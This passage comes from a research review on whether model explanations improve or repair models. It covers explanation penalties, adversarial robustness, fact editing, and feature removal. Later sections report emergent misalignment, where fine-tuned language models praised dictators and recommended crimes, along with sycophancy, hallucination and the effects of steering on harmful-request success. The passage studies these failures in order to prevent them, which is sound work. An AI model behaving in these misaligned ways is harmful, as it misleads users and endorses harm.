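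These tests show that the loss works as designed under ideal conditions, where the researchers knew what and where the cue was and marked it perfectly.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tested the idea on a cue that had not been added deliberately. In a public collection of skin lesion photographs, about half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the cancerous ones do. A network trained on these photographs learns to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Rieger and colleagues wrote a program to find the patches by colour, then penalised the network for giving them any importance. Their method, called CDEP, measures importance by contextual decomposition, which splits the output into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the part due to everything else.

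The table gives results on test photographs without patches, averaged over three runs. AUC is the chance that the network rates a random cancerous lesion as more suspicious than a random harmless one. F1 combines the share of cancers the network found with the share of lesions it flagged that were cancerous.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs, no penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Photographs with patches left out, no penalty | 0.88 | 0.59 |
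| All photographs, gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| All photographs, CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP did best, improving F1 by five points, but leaving out the photographs with patches improved it by three. Leaving them out requires the same knowledge of where the patches are, but no explanation of the network. The remaining two points are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was up to 1.2 points. They may still be real, since CDEP could learn from the thousands of harmless lesions in the photographs that were left out. The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because limited computer memory kept Rieger and colleagues from tuning it properly.

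Rieger and colleagues also gave each digit in MNIST its own colour, then inverted the colours in the test images. The ordinary network scored 0.2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, and the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalising the importance of single pixels, which on their own show only colour, but not of the groups of pixels that make up a shape. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to grey would solve the task. Still, the task shows a limit of marking regions, since the same pixels carry both colour and shape. One way around this limit is concept supervision, in which people label properties, such as "has a closed loop", and the network learns to predict the properties first and the answer from them. The labels put even more human knowledge into training, so they raise the same question about where a gain comes from.

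### X-rays

The most direct evidence against the method comes from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They tested whether networks with better heat maps also generalise better. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, using a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image. In training, 90% of the sick patients' images came from one source and 90% of the healthy patients' from another. The test reversed this pattern, so a network that had learned to recognise the source would do badly on the test. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction of the X-ray beam as the spurious cue and a mask made of boxes marking the relevant regions.

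They compared several kinds of training:

- GradMask and the penalty from Ross and colleagues both reduce gradients outside the mask.
- ActDiff makes the network's activations on an image similar to those on a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two apart, and trains the first to prevent this.
- In the control, the network sees only the shuffled copies during training, and no penalty or explanation is involved.

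Overlap in the table measures how closely the strongest parts of the heat map match the mask, from 0 to 1. All figures are averages over ten runs, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
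| Adversarial version | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between better heat maps and better performance on the X-rays. On the heart task, the control had the best AUC, although its maps were no better than the ordinary network's. On pneumonia, ActDiff generalised best with slightly worse maps than the ordinary network, while GradMask had the best maps and did no better than guessing. Better maps did go with better performance on an artificial task the team built, which fits the decoy results.

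Removing a harmless cue can also reduce performance. When the direction of the beam was unrelated to pneumonia, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for GradMask and 0.60 for ActDiff.

Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test extreme. Heat maps are also an imperfect measure of what a network relies on, which may explain some of the missing relationship. But the methods had one advantage, because the team tuned them on validation images with the same reversed pattern as the test images. A hospital that had such images could simply train on them. Usually the validation data contain the same cue as the training data, so they can't reveal the problem. For this situation, Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the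 first two terms of the loss are about equal.

### Film reviews

For text, annotators highlight rationales, the words that justify an answer. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called BigBird to judge whether short film reviews were positive, and tested it on other reviews of films, restaurants and products. They did the same for a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tried three ways of computing the model's explanation and six ways of comparing it with the rationale, making 18 combinations.

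None of the 18 versions of the penalty significantly improved results on data like the training data. On new datasets, some helped a lot and others did harm. On long film reviews, accuracy ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, compared with 89.8% without the penalty. On the sentence task, the score on new data ranged from 40.9 to 55.3, compared with 46.2 without it. Explanations based on attention (the weights the model uses to combine information from different words) worked best for reviews, and those based on gradients worked best for sentences. No single way of comparing explanations with rationales was best for both. A developer would therefore need test data from the new setting to know which version to use.

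Gains also depended on the kind of rationale. Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual highlights with a general list of emotional words, which were marked as important wherever they appeared. On the new datasets, the list often worked as well as the highlights and sometimes better. But on artificial sentences that tested specific skills, such as handling typos, only one of the six versions with a word list beat the model trained without a penalty.

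Some of the gains come from baseline runs that happened to score low. Joshi and colleagues averaged three runs, and without the penalty, accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same type of model, the same penalty on attention and 15 runs. The gain on long film reviews was 2.1 points, compared with 6.3 in the original experiment. The measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. Most of the gain came from having fewer runs that went badly.

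### How a model can satisfy the penalty and still use the cue

A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. In the two-input classifier, suppose the model's sofa term is $2\tanh(10x_2)$ instead of $2x_2$. The term still goes from −2 to 2 when a sofa appears, so the predictions on every training photograph stay the same. But $x_2$ is always −1 or 1, where the curve is almost flat, so the penalty falls from 3.72 to about $10^{-14}$. The model still gives a cat in a garden a probability of 50%.

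*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives the general rule that a model's curvature limits how much its gradient can change between nearby inputs. A small gradient at a training example is therefore a useful guide to the gradient at nearby inputs only if the curvature is low.

Ferreira and colleagues penalised the attention in BigBird's top layer for falling on words outside the rationale, then checked the model with attribution methods that the penalty did not use. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement between top-layer attention and the rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement changed much less under two methods that follow information through the whole network, going from 59.0 to 64.5 on one and from 58.5 to 58.4 on the other. The lower layers had already mixed information from different words, so changing the top layer's attention had little effect on which words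 the model used. Yet these models did best on new data, so greater reliance on the words in the rationale can't be the reason.

They then required the explanation loss to stay low, using an explanation that covers all the layers. This time the other methods also indicated that the model relied on the highlighted words. But its score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on ordinary test reviews and from 91.0 to 89.6 on long film reviews. With a gradient-based explanation, the score on long film reviews fell to 75.8. The highlights probably leave out words that help with the task, and a model confined to them loses that information.

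Cues can also lie inside the area that a person marks as relevant, where no penalty applies. Viviano and colleagues suggest a related problem, that their networks may have learned patterns from inside the mask that also respond to things outside it. Mathematically, explanations and predictions don't have to change together either. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers altered a network's weights to change its explanations while its outputs stayed about the same.

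### Where the new information comes from

In the example with the ears and the sofa, the training photographs can't show which of the two makes an animal a cat, so the person who marks the sofa adds the missing fact. In Ross's thesis, a network trained on the dataset with two rules reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples when told to ignore everything but the corners, compared with almost 10,000 without the marks.

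Researchers can test whether the explanation contributes anything by giving the same marks to a method that computes no explanation. The skin-lesion study did this by leaving out photographs and the X-ray study by shuffling pixels, and both got much of the gain from training on explanations, or more. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) used the marks to choose which parts of the input to disturb, and trained the network to keep its answer when those parts changed. This beat every earlier method in the comparison across four datasets. Adding a light penalty on gradients, which serve as the explanation, gave the best results, so the explanation did contribute something, although the marks seem to account for most of the gain.

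Ross and colleagues still have a fair argument for the penalty. Someone who disturbs the irrelevant parts of an input has to decide what a sensible disturbance is, and this differs between X-rays, text and tables of measurements. A person's marks of what is irrelevant may also be wrong in places, and a penalty discourages the model from using an input without removing it. On this account, the explanation is a convenient way to give the model what a person knows.

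Another control is to use the same annotation time to label more data. Joshi and colleagues timed hired workers, who took 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight words in a review that already had a label, and 263 seconds to do both. They estimated that, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting would improve a model's performance on new datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

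The 30-minute result is weaker evidence for explanations than it sounds, because 30 minutes is only enough to highlight 16 of the 1,000 reviews, which seems too few to teach a model much about sentiment. The comparison also favoured highlighting, because the new labels came from different people than the original ones and small numbers of them made the model slightly worse. With 48 hours of work, extra labelling did better than highlighting. On reviews that people had edited to change their meaning, the models got the original and all its edited versions right in 77.1% of cases after extra labelling, 73.4% after highlighting and 78.7% after both. By then the highlighters had run out of reviews, since 48 hours is enough for 1,556 and there were only 1,000. Highlighting is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that has a fixed set of examples and little time, but a team that can collect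 more examples should probably label them.

Researchers could also keep the penalty but highlight the same number of words at random. These highlights would carry no knowledge of the task, so any remaining gain must come from the penalty's general effect on training, such as making the model less sensitive to its inputs. This is worth testing because Ferreira and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the number of bad runs without making models rely on the right words. Shuffling real rationales between examples is a stricter test, because it keeps the style of the highlights but breaks their connection with the text.

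In one experiment, Ross and colleagues used explanations that came only from the model. They trained a network without marking any inputs, then marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trained again. After one or two rounds on the decoy digits and the flower data, the network stopped depending on the planted cue and did better on the test, though no person had said where the cue was. An expert or test data without the cue is still needed to tell which of the resulting networks is right for the right reasons. In the last round on the digits, some networks went back to using the grey squares, and test accuracy was unstable on a set of online discussions about religion and atheism.

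### Gradient penalties and adversarial attacks

One kind of explanation penalty needs no annotator at all. In his thesis, Ross marked every input as irrelevant, which makes the model less sensitive to everything. He wanted to protect networks against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model fail. The loss is the prediction error $H$ plus a penalty on its gradient:

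$$L(w) = H + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x H \rVert_2^2.$$

The fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, shows why this should help. It moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error, which raises the error by roughly

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each gradient is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the small changes to each pixel together raise the error by about 0.78, which is enough to cut the probability of the right answer from nearly 100% to about 46%. With smaller gradients, the attacker has to change the image more to have the same effect.

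Ross tested the gradient penalty on MNIST and two other image datasets of digits and letters. He compared it with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. When the attacked images came from a different model, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for changes up to 0.3, the size used in its training, and the gradient penalty was generally better for larger ones. When the attacker could see the model, the penalised network did better than an undefended one but lost accuracy faster than the adversarially trained one. The two defences failed on different images, and on one dataset using both gave the best protection against most attacks.

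Testing each network on images made to fool the others helps reveal networks that only appear robust. Defensive distillation, another defence compared, seemed to resist attacks on MNIST because its gradients had shrunk to zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. Images made with other models fooled it easily. The penalised networks passed this test. However, most of the accuracy figures come from single-step attacks, and attacks that take many small steps can usually do more damage. Ross tried such attacks but found that accuracy was no longer a good measure, because the altered digits often looked like the wrong digit to people too.

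The gain in robustness owes nothing to human knowledge of the task and little to explanation, since nobody looks at a gradient during training. Drucker and Le Cun proposed almost the same penalty in 1992, under the name double backpropagation, to improve generalisation. Ross describes the penalty as acting on the model's saliency map, which is mathematically correct but does not change the training. He adds evidence that robustness and interpretability are compatible, because networks with smoother gradients were both harder to fool and easier to interpret.

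### Rationales for language models

Results for text models are still mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews work on models similar to BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In some studies, training on rationales reduced unintended gender bias in hate speech detection, or improved performance on both familiar and new kinds of text. In others, it did not reliably help on new kinds of text, and a 2024 study that used readers' eye movements instead of highlights found mostly no improvement. This is consistent with what Joshi and Ferreira reported.

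More recent work often drops the attribution and trains models on written reasons. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to write both a label and an explanation, then tests it on unseen datasets. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examines how fine-tuning with written rationales affects reliability as well as performance. A gain from this kind of training would not show whether explaining a model improves it, because the reasons are extra training text written by people or another model and do not explain the model being trained.

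The experiments with penalties used small image networks and text models far smaller than current ones, and larger models might behave differently. They have more layers that could carry a cue the penalty doesn't detect, but they also start with more knowledge of the world and may depend less on chance patterns in a small training set.

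## Whether explanations help find and repair a model's faults

Training on explanations works only if someone already knows which cue the model should ignore, and developers usually don't. They have a model that seems to work, and they want to use explanations to find out whether it has a fault, which part is responsible, and how to remove the fault without breaking anything else. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

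### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Suppose an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in some of the images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help her notice. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so that the cue always appeared with one class. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images moved its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

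For heat maps, they measured how similar two maps look, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
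| Sound model on tagged X-rays, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against sound model, on X-rays without tags | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the model ignores it, so an engineer could not conclude much from a bright tag. On X-rays without tags, three of the methods gave noticeably different maps for the two models. The engineer could not make this comparison because she has only one model, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

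Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants heard in advance that the model might rely on spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, and a ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction. The table gives median ratings.

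| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they were given a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV did help slightly, lowering the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and leaving the sound model's at 4. However, a rating of 3 is neutral, and a hospital would probably not withdraw a model because of it.

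*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the result is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on cues the user does not know about, and concludes that some types may work.

A year later, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) wrote in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that they had yet to see explanations used successfully to debug a model. They describe an experiment in which people studied a model's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers on new images. Some kinds of heat map helped when the model told huskies from wolves by the background, but none helped people predict the mistakes of an otherwise accurate model on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Snow behind a wolf is easy to see and name, while the ImageNet model's mistakes probably had no single cause of that kind.

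The textbook's remark was a little too strong even in 2023, because explanations had already helped with faults in the data. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test example $z$ would change if one training example $z_j$ had been missing. For weights $\hat w$ and $n$ training examples, the change is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w L(z,\hat w)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z_j,\hat w),$$

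where $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around $\hat w$. The value is large and positive when learning from $z_j$ moved the weights in a direction that also helps on $z$, and negative when $z_j$ did harm. Orgad and colleagues report that Koh and Liang used this in 2017 to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used it to find harmful demonstrations in robot training data, and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the data. Here the step from finding to repair is short, because the explanation is a list of training examples and the developer can delete or relabel them.

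### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Developers might expect to fix a fault at the place where it arises, and methods for editing facts in language models seemed to confirm this. One of them, ROME, edits a single MLP layer, which its designers chose using a technique called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing had helped.

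Causal tracing works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

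$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.46, their effect would be about 0.5, and a researcher would infer that those layers carry much of the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they used the editing method ROME to replace the true answer with a false one at nine different layers, and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose towards 1. If knowing where a fact is stored helped in editing it, edits should have worked best at the layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success,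 and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within those layers changed them.

ROME reached an average score above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, to see whether tracing predicted the success of those edits better. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. Their results cover simple facts in two fairly small models.

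This weakens the claim that understanding guides repair, without refuting it. Tracing did help researchers discover that MLP layers matter for facts, and that the last word of the subject is a good place to make the edit. It narrowed the search, which researchers then finished by trial and error. The result also affects the many studies that confirm a component causes a behaviour by editing that component and watching the behaviour change. If an edit can work where the behaviour doesn't originate, a successful edit is weak evidence about the origin.

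### Removing features from a biased classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, carried out the whole sequence on one small model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the data could not show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

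1. Use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as features, and estimate how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if each feature's activation $a$ were zero. The simplest estimate is $(0-a)\,\partial m/\partial a$. If a feature has activation 2 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, removing it should add about 0.6. The team used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten steps. This left 67 features that mattered.
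2. Read each feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. Some of them, for example, promoted words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data to recover any lost accuracy.

Marks and colleagues tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender accuracy of 50% is ideal because it means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

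| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading them (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

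This is a much better result than anything in the study of heat maps, and the explanation clearly contributed to it. People who read the features chose as well as a procedure that could see balanced data, and better for the worst group. But the last row shows that a team with balanced data could have done slightly better by training on it, without using autoencoders or reading features, so SHIFT is for cases where nobody can get such data.

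Marks and colleagues say that the method doesn't require anyone to know the unwanted cue in advance. In principle this is right, since the list of features comes from the classifier and not from someone's suspicion. But the experiment did not test it, because the people who read the features had also built the biased dataset. Like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned, they already knew the cue. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of words, while the make of an X-ray scanner might not be. And the autoencoders fail to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, so a cue could lie in the part they miss.

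### Fine-tuning without the unwanted lesson

Language models can learn much stranger lessons than a link between nursing and women. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Two methods published in 2025 use a model's internals to keep it from learning such lessons, without changing the training data.

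Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, is the work of Casademunt and colleagues. The developer finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h.$$

The model then can't use the concept to fit the training data, so it has to fit them some other way.

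Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a very similar procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read each response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The responses were identical, so the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf kept the main directions of this difference and projected them out during fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

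The explanation was evidently right about something, but the procedure also removed the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. That might not matter when the narrow behaviour is bad advice, but developers normally fine-tune a model because the data contain something worth learning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that anything that prevents learning, including a learning rate of zero, will prevent emergent misalignment.

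Riché and colleagues therefore built nine tests in which the training data show a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data are reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The tests covered models of up to 70 billion parameters. On average, CAFT fell short of the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The best existing methods included preventative steering, which uses persona vectors, and inoculation prompting, which only involves telling the model to show the unwanted trait during training and dropping that instruction afterwards. Riché and colleagues were also promoting a method of their own, which did better than all of these. They acknowledge that the margins of error are wide and that results varied a lot from test to test.

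### Persona vectors and their side effects

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, developers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

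$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model runs suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies some of the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less. Suppose the training data would raise a model's flattery from 2 to 10 on some scale. If the vector adds 6 points during training, the weights only have to add another 2, and the model scores 4 once the vector is removed.

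Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited the method on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged either sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) or hallucination (making things up). This raised the trait from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table shows how the strongest preventative steering changed the trait and the score on HarmBench, which measures how often harmful requests succeed.

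| Trait in the data | Model | Trait with strongest steering | Successful attacks, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

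Steering reduced the target trait only partly, and in one case hardly at all. The hallucination vector changed how often the models refused harmful requests much more than how often they hallucinated. Most of the change in refusal came with weak steering, when hallucination was still above 96%. Steering may have partly restored normal refusal, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal by itself. Even so, the vector clearly represents more than hallucination.

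Sycophancy steering also had an unwanted side effect on Qwen2.5-14B, raising compliance with the unsafe requests in another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these side effects. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller changes may be noise.

### Editing after training, and changing the data

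CAFT and preventative steering both act during training. Repairing a model that has already learned an unwanted behavior seems harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the unwanted directions out of the weights after fine-tuning, and none removed the misaligned tendency. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the signal formed again within the directions he had cleared.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from three models fine-tuned separately from the same original. Researchers ranked attention heads by their contribution to misaligned behaviour, and three of the top five were the same in every model. Replacing the selected heads' contributions with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers far more than doing the same with random heads from the same layers, and the answers stayed coherent. Locating the heads helped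 here, but the comparison was less demanding than the one Hase and colleagues made, and it doesn't show that the selected heads were the best place to intervene. The method also requires the original model, which the developers of a fine-tuned model usually have.

They could also just train the model on better examples, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on realignment data brought emergent misalignment close to zero in most cases, whichever task had caused it. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that internal changes that earlier work had treated as signs of misalignment did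 not consistently track the model's behaviour. Their results cast doubt on some of the explanations as well as on retraining.

### When repair has worked

The successful repairs began with a fault that someone could name, and gender, recklessness and flattery are all easy to describe. Methods that use directions need a description or examples of the unwanted trait, so developers must first find the fault some other way, usually by noticing bad behaviour. SHIFT could in principle reveal a fault nobody has named, because a person reads whatever features the classifier uses. Testing it with readers who don't know the bias would show whether it does so in practice. Influence functions can also start from a single wrong answer, if particular training examples caused it.

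The repair also has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which is hard to establish with one score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment behaved very differently, and some evaluations do not distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. A method that lowers the overall rate may have removed one fault and left another, or only made the model less capable.

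Finally, explanations were most useful when better data were unavailable. Riché and colleagues treat training on clean data as a near-ideal reference for the other methods, and training on balanced data did slightly better than SHIFT. Orgad and colleagues expect targeted repairs to take fewer resources than retraining, but describe them as "not yet fully practical". Most methods require access to the weights, and SHIFT needs autoencoders that take a lot of computation to train. Since the autoencoders need to be trained only once per language model, removing features makes most sense for a developer who has several classifiers built on the same model and no balanced data for any of them.

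## Whether interpretability tools beat methods that need no understanding

The gender classifier is the clearest case so far of an explanation leading to a repair, but a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also works well on that task. Sam Marks, first author of the paper that introduced SHIFT, acknowledged this in an online discussion. He said it showed the task was easier than expected and made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones.

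Any tool built from an understanding of a model should be compared with methods that don't require that understanding. A developer who wants to change a model's behavior can already rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, and one who wants to detect something in its activations can train a simple probe. An interpretability tool is worth using only if it works better than these methods, or works as well for less money and effort.

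Comparing interpretability tools only with one another can hide that none of them is worth using. In the AxBench benchmark, for example, one such tool scored 0.239 at steering, 45% higher than another's 0.165, but prompting scored 0.894. Orgad and colleagues list the lack of rigorous comparisons with alternatives among the field's main methodological problems.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

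Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders against simple methods more thoroughly than most other tools. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$, a list of numbers from one place in the model, into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

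The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Each row of the table $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding $x$ and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to learn. Afterwards, a language model usually reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it.

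Training an SAE can discard information that a probe needs. Suppose an activation is (3.4, 3.7) and the SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, at strengths 3.4 and 3.7, rebuild the activation exactly. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ per active feature, the loss is 0 for error plus 1 for the two features. The third feature alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4). Its squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, so the total loss is only 0.75. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward the second reconstruction, which drops the remainder, (0.4, −0.3). If that remainder distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, a probe on the original activation can detect the difference, but a probe on the SAE's features can't.

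To steer a model with an SAE, the developer fixes one feature at a chosen strength, decodes the result and adds back the part of the original activations that the SAE failed to rebuild. Steering can only be as accurate as the feature's label. If a feature labelled "baseball" responds to any ball game, the developer will get the wrong behaviour.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee good features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs tested on artificial data with known features explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability.

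### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on these models. The methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

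The first task was to detect whether a text contained the concept. The second was to steer the model to include the concept while answering an unrelated request. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

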